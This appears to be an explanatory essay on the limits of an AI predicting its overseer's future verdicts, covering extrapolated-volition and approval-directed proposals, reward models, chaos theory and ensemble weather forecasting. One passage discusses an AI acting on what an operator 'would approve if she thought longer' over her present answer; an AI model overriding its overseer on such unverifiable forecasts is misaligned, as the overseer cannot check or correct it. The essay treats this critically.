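# Limits on Predicting a Human Overseer's Future Judgments

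## Why would an AI need to predict what its overseer would endorse?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them want. Much of its theory concerns a system that acts and a person, called the overseer (or operator), whose judgment the system should follow. A verdict is the overseer's answer for or against a proposed action. A system that takes hundreds of small steps an hour cannot stop for a verdict on each one, so it has to estimate what the overseer would say. Some researchers go further and propose that an AI should act on the verdict the overseer would reach if she thought about the matter more than she has so far.

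An AI that predicts what its overseer would endorse is forecasting a human being. Forecasts of some physical systems have limits that a bigger computer would not remove. For example, no meteorologist can predict the weather on a particular day three months from now. It is less clear whether forecasts of an overseer have the same kind of limit, and the answer depends a good deal on which of her judgments the system is trying to forecast.

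### When literal obedience fails

The simplest alternative to prediction is to do what the overseer says. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early essay on what a very powerful AI should aim for, gives an example where this goes wrong. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows that the diamond is in box B. If the helper does as Fred asks, Fred gets an empty box.

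Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his decision, and what Fred wants in the fuller sense, box B, his volition. Yudkowsky explains what is wrong with handing over box A in several ways, which rely on predictions that Fred will later wish he had chosen box B, or that he would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was. A helper who uses either prediction is already modeling a Fred who differs slightly from the one making the request.

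Fred's case is easy because one fact, the diamond's location, settles it. A case is harder when the assistant has no such fact to look up. For example, an operator at a research hospital has told her AI assistant to share whatever would help outside scientists. The assistant holds a medical data set that would help them a great deal. It contains no names, but a few patients have such unusual histories that a determined reader might work out who they are. Her instruction, read literally, covers the release, and if the assistant asked her today, she would be inclined to say yes. In a week, after talking to a colleague or lying awake thinking about one of those patients, she might say no, or she might say yes with more conviction.

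### Three proposals

Yudkowsky proposed an AI that acts on humankind's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further in one another's company. The AI would predict what people would want under those conditions and act where their wishes agree.

Yudkowsky did not fix how much reflection an extrapolation should include. In one of his examples, a person plans to get a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would see and prefer a simpler method after another week of thinking. In another, Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, has to say what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of education first, and Yudkowsky expected that different possible futures of Fred would write different programs. Yudkowsky graded extrapolations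 by distance. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance, their present self could not understand the conclusion. He also foresaw that some volitions would be hard to predict, a property he called spread, and he wanted a young AI to call a programmer in such cases instead of guessing.

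The same essay contains a good objection to these ideas. Yudkowsky wrote that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and quick to meddle. Yudkowsky thought an AI would call for different precautions. Still, an operator who is told that she would approve if she thought longer can't easily check the claim, which is only as reliable as the forecast behind it.

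Eight years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to specify such a procedure exactly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term "indirect normativity" for describing what is good by describing how to find out. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. His summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, proposes putting an emulation of a human being (a computer model of a particular brain) in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and adopting whatever values it eventually settles on.

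The resources were to include unlimited computing power. Christiano expected the emulated person to begin by building a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues, perhaps made up of copies of herself. Nobody would have to carry out this process. As one reader pointed out in the discussion below the summary, the AI need only reason about what it would probably produce. The AI would therefore be predicting what a person who will never exist would conclude, with no limit on how much she could reflect.

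Another reader in that discussion objected that such a process "could exhibit chaotic behavior". The person has to create her surroundings from scratch, so her first choices about them could shape all her later decisions. Christiano had acknowledged that her values might shift. Anyone who wakes up beside an infinitely powerful computer will soon conclude that she is in a hypothetical situation, and may then change her mind about how much people in hypotheticals matter.

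Christiano also applied the idea to single actions. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* (Arbital is a wiki that carries copies of his essays), he defines a function U′ which assigns to each possible action *a* the answer to a question: how good would I judge *a* to be, "after an idealized process of reflection"? The AI then takes the action with the highest expected value,

E[U′(*a*)] = Σ *u* · P(U′(*a*) = *u*),

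where the sum runs over every judgment *u* that the reflection might end in, each weighted by its probability. Christiano thought actions easier to judge than whole futures of the world, since to evaluate a whole future we might have to become very different people.

His third proposal, from December 2014, assumes only an ordinary amount of reflection. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate it on a scale from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not actually rate anything, so he can be away while many copies of Arthur consult their predictions of him.

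Christiano chose a period of a few hours because someone who thinks for a very long time may end up with surprising priorities, whereas a few hours at a desk under normal conditions is close to real life. He added that short periods "are much easier to predict".

Hugh rates actions on a scale because Arthur will usually be unsure what Hugh would say. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across, even though Hugh might never have accepted the risk. Christiano proposes that Hugh rate a wrong crossing very low and needless caution only slightly below the best action. If a needless detour earns 0.995, for example, the detour has the higher expected rating. To make this comparison, Arthur needs a probability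 for each answer Hugh might give, not just a single best guess.

Christiano doubted that an agent would have serious trouble working out what its overseer approves of, because he expected a sophisticated AI to be good at such predictions. That seems right for many kinds of ignorance about people, because a smarter system reads more, remembers more and makes better inferences from the same evidence. But his argument depends on the answer being there for a smart enough system to find.

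### What developers do now

No company has built any of the three designs in full. A humbler relative of approval-direction is common in the training of language models, under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at two answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

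P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model is therefore a learned forecast of human approval, but a limited one. It usually combines judgments from many raters, so it doesn't describe any particular overseer, and the raters made those judgments fairly quickly.

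Developers also write guidance that requires their models to predict people's judgments. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have forbidden or would forbid if asked. (Principals are the parties whose instructions the model should weigh, namely Anthropic, the businesses that deploy the model, and its users.) Anthropic also accepts the kinds of reliance on the model that a user would endorse on reflection. A model can test its guess about what a principal would forbid by asking the principal. Predicting what a user would endorse on reflection means predicting a reflective verdict, the verdict a person would give after further thought, which is only well defined once someone states how much thought and what kind.

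### Three targets

In the hospital case the assistant might be trying to predict any of three things.

An AI assistant might want to predict how its operator would answer a question if it asked her now. Reward models are meant to predict something like this, and the guidance about actions a principal would forbid concerns a similar judgment. The assistant can check its prediction by asking the operator, but that interrupts her.

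The assistant might want to predict the verdict its overseer would reach after a week's thought. Approval-directed agents, which predict her verdict after a few hours' thought, fall between this and predicting the verdict she would give now. The assistant can check this forecast too, by waiting, but "a week's thought" doesn't specify how she spends the week. She might reach a different verdict after a week alone with the file than after a week that included lunch with a privacy lawyer. If nobody specifies which week is meant, the assistant may be trying to predict something that has no definite answer.

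Or the AI might want to predict the verdict its overseer would reach after idealized reflection, which is the target of indirect normativity and of the more extreme extrapolations in coherent extrapolated volition. No one will ever observe this verdict, so no one can score a forecast of it. The verdict may also depend on small things. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions people who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought on a particular day in early childhood, and who doubt they would have had it later otherwise. Such memories are weak evidence, since people don't reliably remember how their own thinking developed. The supplement also makes a more general argument, about imaginary aliens trying to predict human values a million years in advance. The aliens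 would have to anticipate moral arguments that humans had not yet invented, and then work out which ones humans would find persuasive. Predicting the result of idealized reflection involves much the same task.

### Two kinds of forecast

A point prediction names one outcome, such as "the operator will say yes." A distributional prediction gives a probability to each possible outcome, such as 70% yes and 30% no. One verdict cannot show whether the 70% was right, so evaluating such forecasts requires many verdicts. A forecaster is calibrated if events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If the assistant forecasts a 70% chance of approval for each of a hundred different requests and the operator approves about seventy, its forecasts at that level are calibrated.

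A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. Suppose that over the years the operator approves 80% of all requests to release data. An assistant that answers "80%" every time, without opening the file, will be perfectly calibrated but will have learned nothing about the data set in question. The long-run figure of 80% is the base rate, and the predictability horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast is no better than the base rate. When the assistant predicts the operator's verdict after a week, lead time is measured in days. When it predicts her verdict after idealized reflection, the natural measure is the amount of thinking that separates the operator of today from the one who gives the verdict.

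More data and more intelligence extend some predictability horizons. Others hardly move because the system is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in its starting state grow into large differences later. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that no intelligence can reliably make certain predictions, and that these seem to include some predictions about human brains. If that holds for the operator's verdict on the data set, Christiano's confidence in a sophisticated predictor was misplaced, at least for exact predictions. The paper adds, however, that statistical predictions might still be possible, and both of Christiano's rules for choosing an action require only an expected value. An assistant that can never know whether the operator will say yes next week might still know that the chance is 70%, and that might be enough. Which of the three targets (the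 verdict given now, the verdict after a week's thought, the verdict after idealized reflection), if any, has a predictability horizon, and does it matter?

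## What makes a system unpredictable beyond a certain time?

A system is deterministic if its present state fixes everything it will do later. Someone who knew that state exactly, knew the system's rules, and had a fast enough computer could forecast it as far ahead as they liked. But measurements have limited precision. A thermometer, for example, gives only a few digits, so a forecast based on its readings starts from a state that is slightly wrong, and the same is true of every other forecast.

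The meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model* (1965) that people can predict the tides about as accurately several years ahead as several days ahead, because the tides essentially repeat. The weather doesn't, and weather forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach.

### How small errors grow

The technical name for the growth of tiny differences in a chaotic system is sensitive dependence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives a weak and a strong definition of it. Under the weak definition, there is some fixed distance such that, arbitrarily close to any starting state, there is another state whose path eventually gets at least that far away. The separation may take any amount of time, and most of the neighboring states may never separate at all. The strong definition requires almost all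 neighboring states to separate, and to do so exponentially:

δ(*t*) = δ₀e^(λ*t*).

Here δ₀ is the error at the start, δ(*t*) is the error at time *t*, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby states move apart. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, write its exact definition with two limits:

λ = lim(*t*→∞) lim(δ₀→0) (1/*t*) ln(δ(*t*)/δ₀).

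The order of the limits matters. One first makes the initial error vanishingly small, then averages its growth over a very long time. Small errors grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative.

Exponential growth alone doesn't make a system chaotic. If two bank accounts earn the same compound interest and start a cent apart, the gap between them grows exponentially, but they aren't chaotic because their balances can rise forever. The paths of a chaotic system stay within bounds. They keep stretching apart and folding back among one another, and they never settle into a repeating pattern. Mathematicians and physicists don't agree on a single definition of chaos, but much of the literature assumes a deterministic system with these features and a positive Lyapunov exponent.

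The growth law leads directly to a time limit on forecasts. Let Δ be the largest error that a forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful at the time *T* when the error reaches Δ:

Δ = δ₀e^(λ*T*), so ln(Δ/δ₀) = λ*T*, and *T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

If Δ is the typical distance between two random states, then *T* is roughly the predictability horizon, because a forecast with errors that large is no better than guessing from the base rate.

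Because *T* depends on the logarithm of the initial error, making that error *k* times smaller increases *T* by only (ln *k*)/λ. Suppose that errors double every three days, about the rate Lorenz once gave for errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller, or halving it about ten times, then adds about 30 days to *T*. The next thousandfold reduction adds another 30. To see an extra year ahead, forecasters would have to make their initial errors more than 10³⁶ times smaller.

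### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, worked through this arithmetic for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball bounces between them at constant speed. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the disks are at least *L* = 5 cm apart.

If two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance δ apart, they hit its curved surface at places where it faces slightly different directions. These directions differ by at least δ/*R* radians, and reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2δ/*R* to each other. After traveling the 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least (2*L*/*R*)δ = 5δ apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, so the Lyapunov exponent is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

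If someone knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, then after 12 bounces the error is at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit a disk in the center could miss it. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only ln 1000 / ln 5, or about four bounces.

Measuring the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width would not extend the forecast. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, it would make the ball's velocity less certain, and the forecast would fail after a similar number of bounces. Heninger also considered treating the ball as a quantum object from the start, but its wave function spreads as fast as the ordinary error and covers the whole board soon after the twelfth bounce. A quantum calculation then gives only a probability for each place the ball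 might be.

More intelligence would not help much in predicting the ball's path, because the rules are already simple enough that one could trace it with a straightedge and compass. A smarter forecaster could build better cameras, and Heninger allows that a superintelligence might predict the ball better than we can after eight bounces. But a camera accurate to a micrometer already lets us predict about six bounces, and making it ten thousand times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, adds fewer than six more. The calculation assumes nobody touches the ball, so it doesn't show how well someone could play with the flippers.

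The horizon formula uses the Lyapunov exponent, which is an average over a very long time, so over short periods errors can grow faster or slower than the formula predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several standard chaotic models have regions where errors shrink for as long as the system stays there. Lorenz found that in his 28-variable model of the atmosphere, errors of the size that weather stations make took from a few days to a few weeks to become intolerable, depending on the starting pattern of winds. The formula also strictly applies only while errors are very small. In a bounded system, errors eventually stop growing because two states can only get so far apart.

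### A limit that better measurement does not move

However slowly the logarithm grows, it has no ceiling. In a system that obeys the horizon formula at every scale, a forecaster can reach any lead time by starting with a small enough error. This is true of the best-known chaotic system, a set of three equations for a fluid heated from below:

d*x*/d*t* = σ(*y* − *x*), d*y*/d*t* = *x*(*r* − *z*) − *y*, d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − *bz*.

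σ, *r* and *b* are fixed numbers, and nothing in the equations is random. The equations come from Lorenz's 1963 paper *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, which showed that slightly different starting states of such a system can develop into considerably different states.

*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) argues that Lorenz meant something stronger by "the butterfly effect" than many people think. The phrase goes back to a 1972 talk by Lorenz, which drew on his 1969 technical paper about fluids that move on many scales at once. For example, a low-pressure system a thousand kilometers across contains clouds, which contain small eddies. Errors in the clouds double faster than errors in the low-pressure system, and errors in the eddies double faster still. Errors also spread to larger scales, from eddies to clouds to whole storms. Lorenz proposed that some such fluids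 have a finite period of predictability "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error."

Palmer explains this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and ignores any variation inside a box. Suppose that the model gives good forecasts for seven days, and that its owners buy a bigger computer and halve the width of the boxes. The model now includes smaller motions, but errors in those motions grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement buys 3.5 more days, and halving the boxes again buys 1.75 days. An infinite number of halvings would give

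7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

The factor of one half was only for illustration. The theory of turbulence gives a more realistic number, which Palmer derives in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*. In fully turbulent flow, an eddy of size ℓ typically spins at a speed proportional to ℓ^(1/3), so the time it takes to turn over, its size divided by its speed, is proportional to ℓ^(2/3). Halving the size of the eddy multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Palmer assumes that errors in eddies of one size take about one turnover time to spoil the forecast of eddies twice as large. If τ is the time for the last and largest step, the total time for an error to climb from the smallest eddies to the largest is

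τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7τ.

For example, suppose that the largest eddies are 1,000 km across and that τ is one day. The horizon is then about 65 hours, even if the first error is confined to eddies too small to see. The steps that start from eddies smaller than a kilometer take less than 40 minutes in total, so perfect knowledge of those eddies could extend the forecast by less than 40 minutes.

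One formula covers both kinds of limit. Instead of a single Lyapunov exponent, let λ(δ) be the rate at which an error of size δ grows. The horizon is then approximately

*T* = ∫ dδ / (λ(δ) · δ), taken from δ₀ to Δ.

If λ(δ) is the same for errors of every size, the integral gives the logarithm again, and *T* increases without limit as δ₀ approaches zero. In turbulence, Valadão and colleagues find that λ(δ) is proportional to 1/δ², so halving an error quadruples its growth rate. The integral is then proportional to Δ² − δ₀², which stays finite even when δ₀ is zero. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) states more generally that the horizon is strictly finite whenever the growth rate rises fast enough as errors shrink. It also cites a study of an American global forecasting model in which small errors grew much faster than large ones.

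In real fluids, viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, and below that size the ordinary horizon formula applies again, so in principle a forecaster could still gain time by measuring more finely. Valadão and colleagues give a formula for how finely. For a wind of 10 meters per second and eddies a kilometer across, one turnover takes about 100 seconds. Extending the forecast by those 100 seconds would require reducing the initial error by a factor of roughly 1 followed by 13,700 zeros. The random thermal motion of the air's molecules would overwhelm the measurement long before it became that precise.

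When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, strictly have this property. *Beyond chaos* (2025) explains that the effect requires a Lyapunov exponent that goes to infinity, and reports rigorous proofs only for simplified mathematical models. Some laboratory evidence comes from *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), which searched recorded velocities from a turbulent flow for pairs of nearly alike moments and measured how quickly each pair diverged. The pairs showed the different stages of error growth that Lorenz expected.

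### Is the 1969 model a good guide to the atmosphere?

Lorenz's 1969 paper also estimated the limit. With values chosen to resemble the atmosphere, his model gave limits of about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems, and a few weeks for the largest motions. These estimates are much less well supported than the mechanism.

One objection, from *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results that assumed the energy spectrum of a different kind of turbulence. The spectrum, which describes how much energy the flow has at each scale, determines whether the sum of the error times is finite. If the energy falls off as *k*^(−*p*), where *k* is larger for smaller motions, the sum converges only when *p* is less than 3, according to *Upscale and downscale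 error growth*, a 2017 talk from ECMWF, the European weather forecasting center. The turbulence in Palmer's derivation has *p* = 5/3. The two-dimensional flow that matches Lorenz's equation has *p* = 3, so its small eddies are no quicker than its large ones and the sum grows without limit. When the generalized model paired each kind of flow with its own spectrum, the two-dimensional flow had unlimited predictability and a flow with *p* = 5/3 had a finite horizon. Lorenz's conclusion therefore applies only to some fluids.

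Another objection is that the model lacks friction and the baroclinic processes through which storms draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, call it ill suited to measuring the atmosphere's limit for this reason, and note that Lorenz later acknowledged this. They trace the familiar two-week limit instead to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, which extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. *One Saddle Point and Two Types of Sensitivities* (2022) warns against treating an estimate from either the 1963 or the 1969 model as an upper limit for the real atmosphere.

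It is also unclear how often forecasts fail because of errors from the smallest scales. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest initial errors were at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit storm forecasts before errors from small eddies have time to spread to larger scales.

*Butterfly effects*, a 2024 letter in Physics Today, argues that a butterfly cannot cause a tornado because molecular friction dominates at such a small scale. Valadão and colleagues tested a similar idea in a simplified model of turbulence. A disturbance below the scale where viscosity takes over first shrank, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and only later grew exponentially. When they added thermal noise, the disturbance stopped shrinking at the level of the noise, where it was indistinguishable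 from the random motion of molecules. So a small disturbance in a chaotic system may have no traceable effect, even though the system remains unpredictable.

### Other reasons why forecasts fail

A failed forecast is not in itself evidence of chaos. Lorenz listed three general causes of bad weather forecasts: the atmosphere might not be deterministic, the observations might be insufficient, or the forecasting methods might be inadequate. Chaos isn't on the list because it acts through the second cause, making forecasts much less accurate when observations are insufficient. Lorenz also noted that people affect the atmosphere by building lakes and clearing forests, so anyone who claims that the atmosphere is deterministic is also claiming that human behavior is. He doubted that this had much to do with the forecasting failures of his day.

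Better measurement helps predict a chaotic system for a while, but it doesn't help with true randomness. According to standard quantum mechanics, for example, no measurement of a radioactive atom will reveal when it will decay. Chaos and randomness often occur together, since random jostling at the molecular scale introduces small errors that chaos then enlarges.

Missing information can make a system look chaotic. Lorenz wrote that in the 1960s whole hurricanes could pass unnoticed over parts of the ocean. A forecaster who missed one would be badly wrong about the next day's weather on the coast, but a single report from a ship would correct most of the error. Similarly, the hospital's AI assistant might wrongly predict the operator's verdict because it doesn't know that she had lunch with a privacy lawyer. Its forecast might improve a great deal once somebody tells it.

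A wrong model is harder to rule out. Lorenz observed that different forecasters often made quite different forecasts from the same situation, so some of them must have been reasoning badly. To separate this problem from error growth, he ran one model twice from slightly different starting states. Both runs had the same faults, so any difference came from the starting states. This measures how fast errors grow in the model, so any conclusion about the real system depends on the model resembling it closely enough.

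A shortage of computing power is a separate limit from imprecise measurement. Finding the trillionth digit of π requires no measurement, but it takes a computer rather than pencil and paper. In pinball, the calculation is easy, but nobody can know the ball's starting position precisely enough to predict its path for long.

### What would show that chaos sets the limit?

Someone who blames chaos for an AI's repeated failure to predict its operator's verdicts would need to show that small differences grow in the operator's own thinking, and that this happens from nearly all of her states of mind. A cone balanced on its tip will fall in a direction that depends on the slightest nudge, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't count it as chaotic, partly because it is unstable at only one point. An operator who is exactly undecided could be like the cone. Her verdict that day would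 be unpredictable, but we could infer little from it about her other verdicts.

They would also need to show that the growing differences affect what the AI is trying to predict. In Heninger's game, the ball's position is unpredictable after 12 bounces, but its speed never changes, so it stays predictable forever. In Lorenz's 28-variable model, certain quantities still seemed to be statistically predictable after the errors in the full pattern of winds had become large. Even if the activity of single neurons in the operator's brain were chaotic, her verdict on the data set might not depend on it, just as the ball's speed doesn't depend on its position.

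Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory that errors must eventually ruin a forecast does not establish how fast they do so. A claim about a prediction horizon therefore needs a measured error growth rate, the smallest possible initial error and the largest tolerable error. Fitting an exponential curve to the AI's mistakes would not be enough, because an exponential can be fitted to almost any growing error.

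A better test is to improve the AI's information step by step and measure how much further ahead it can predict. If ordinary chaos sets the limit, each tenfold improvement in accuracy should extend the prediction range by about the same amount of time. If errors are spreading up from small, fast processes, as in Lorenz's 1969 model, each improvement should add less than the one before, and the range should level off. If the range keeps doubling as the AI learns more about the operator, the AI was probably just short of information.

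## How do weather forecasters work near the limit of prediction?

Weather forecasters can't remove every error from their starting data, so they try to find out how much those errors matter on a particular day. They do this with an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states or models, which together show the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF, the European forecasting center, began issuing forecasts in 1979 without any estimate of their uncertainty. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, it took more than a decade of research before the center produced its first ensemble forecasts in 1992.

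### Fifty-one forecasts

ECMWF runs 51 forecasts twice a day, each extending 15 days into the future. One forecast, the control, starts from ECMWF's best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The other 50 start from slightly altered versions of that estimate. Each of the 50 also uses slightly altered model physics, because the model's formulas for small processes such as clouds are only approximations. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, a page of its user guide, describes a model with a resolution of about 9 km and 137 vertical levels.

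Forecasters can then estimate probabilities by counting. If 36 of the 51 members have rain in Hamburg on Thursday, the estimated chance of rain is about 71%. The members also show how sensitive the atmosphere currently is. They sometimes stay close together for a week but at other times differ on the position of a storm after three days. A table of average past errors can't distinguish these situations.

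Each altered member is less accurate than the control on average because ECMWF deliberately puts errors into it. On any particular day, though, some altered members may do better than the control, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Forecasters also can't tell from the control alone how wrong it might be.

Forecasters also have to correct for faults that all 51 copies share. ECMWF regularly reruns its current model from dates in the past 20 years, using 11 copies instead of 51, as its *IFS Documentation CY50R1 Part 5 Ensemble Prediction System* describes. If the model usually makes Madrid half a degree too warm in the second week of a July forecast, the reruns will show the error, and forecasters can subtract it.

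### Does the spread match the error?

All 51 forecasts in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. To check for this, forecasters compare the ensemble's spread (the standard deviation of its members) with the actual errors of its average. The comparison is based on the idea that, in a reliable system, one can think of the real weather as another member of the ensemble (Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2017).

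Suppose that the *M* members and the real outcome are all independent draws from one probability distribution with variance σ². The real outcome typically misses the center of the distribution by about σ. The average of the members misses it too, but by much less, because averaging *M* draws divides the variance by *M*. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is therefore

E[(ensemble mean − outcome)²] = σ² + σ²/*M* = σ²(1 + 1/*M*).

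With 50 members, the extra term adds only 2%, so the typical error should almost equal the spread. If the members typically lie 2 degrees from their mean but the mean is typically wrong by 4 degrees, the ensemble is overconfident.

The test needs many forecasts, since one outcome far from the mean could be bad luck. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2018), in *Flow-Dependent Reliability*, found that ECMWF's ensemble largely passed it for winds and pressure patterns in the middle of the mid-latitude atmosphere, at lead times up to at least 10 days. But they averaged over all kinds of weather, and an ensemble could pass on average while being overconfident in some situations and underconfident in others.

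Forecasters also check whether the ensemble's probabilities are calibrated. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* reports results from three months of rain forecasts made six days ahead. When the ensemble gave a 20% chance of more than a millimeter of rain in a day, that much fell about 20% of the time, but when it gave a 90% chance, that much fell only 60% of the time. ECMWF therefore advises users to adjust the probabilities they get from counting ensemble members. The adjustment requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes, which an AI may find hard to collect for one overseer's verdicts.

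### The Brier score

Since anyone can be calibrated by always giving the base rate, forecasters also need a measure that rewards information. A common choice is the Brier score. For *n* forecasts it is

BS = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

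Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Anna looks up the base rate and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben studies the ensemble. He says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 60 days he says 10%, and it rains on 6. Carla has the same information as Ben but likes to give a definite answer, so she says 100% when he says 60%, and 0% when he says 10%.

| Forecaster | Sum of squared errors over 100 days | Brier score |
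|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3² = 21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.9² + 54 × 0.1² = 15 | 0.15 |
| Carla | 16 × 1² + 6 × 1² = 22 | 0.22 |

Carla is right on 78 days out of 100, but she scores slightly worse than Anna, who never looks at the sky. Carla loses the value of her information by forecasting as if she were certain.

A forecaster can't improve her expected score by exaggerating. If the chance of rain is really *q* and she says *p*, her expected score for that day is

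*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when she says *q*. The second term is the same whatever she says, and she could reduce it only by learning something that moves the chance closer to 0 or 1. It is largest when *q* is one half, and the best possible expected score is then 0.25.

To score forecasts of temperature and other quantities that can take many values, meteorologists use the continuous ranked probability score. It amounts to adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as "above 10 degrees" and "above 11 degrees".

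### Why do forecasts fall back on climatology?

Meteorologists call their base rate climatology, meaning the distribution of past weather at a given place and time of year. If an ensemble runs for long enough, its members become about as scattered as the weather in randomly chosen past years. Counting the members then gives roughly the same probabilities as the historical records.

At long enough range, a single forecast is less accurate than the historical average. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) point out in *The Forecast Skill Horizon* that its expected squared error eventually reaches twice the variance of the climatology. Suppose the temperature in a town on May 1 varies from year to year with variance *v*. Always predicting the average gives an expected squared error of *v*. A forecast made too far ahead is like the temperature on May 1 of some unrelated year. It varies independently of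 the real temperature, so the expected squared difference between them is *v* + *v* = 2*v*.

A single forecast becomes worse than the long-run average while it still contains some information. The mean of a large ensemble largely avoids this, because the members' unpredictable differences cancel out and the mean drifts back toward the long-run average as the signal fades. Buizza and Leutbecher therefore use ensembles to measure the forecast horizon, which they define as the lead time at which the ensemble stops beating climatology by a statistically significant margin.

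### How far ahead can forecasters see?

Forecasts of daily weather in the mid-latitudes are reliable for nine or ten days, according to Penn State's *Predictability Limit*, which describes a 2019 study by the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's team ran two leading weather models from nearly perfect starting conditions before a cold surge in northern Europe and before heavy rains in China. The models predicted the weather patterns reasonably well up to about two weeks ahead. The team concluded that forecasters could gain another four or five days over the coming decades before reaching the limit. Zhang said the study demonstrated conclusively that a limit exists, which is a strong claim to base on simulations of two events.

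Buizza and Leutbecher found longer horizons in a year of ECMWF's actual forecasts. For conditions at one moment at one point on the model's grid, the ensemble outperformed climatology for 16 to 23 days. This doesn't really contradict Zhang, because a forecast barely better than the base rate isn't reliable in the everyday sense. At three weeks, the ensemble's probabilities can still differ slightly from the base rate, but few people could use so small a difference.

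*Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) used the same test to compare forecasts of different quantities. The table gives the paper's horizons, in days, for the temperature about a kilometer and a half above sea level. "Over" means the forecasts still had skill when they ended.

| What the ensemble forecasts | North of 30°N | Tropics | South of 30°S |
|---|---|---|---|
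| One moment, with details down to about 170 km | 23 | 22 | 16.5 |
| Two-day average, same detail | 25 | 26 | 18 |
| Eight-day average, same detail | over 28 | over 28 | 25 |
| One moment, only features of about 3,000 km or more | over 32 | 26.5 | 23 |

They also found longer horizons in the northern winter than in the northern summer, when small, fast thunderstorms matter more. For monthly averages of sea-surface temperature in parts of the tropical Pacific, the horizon was up to a year. So a horizon for "the weather" means little unless one specifies a quantity, a region and a scale.

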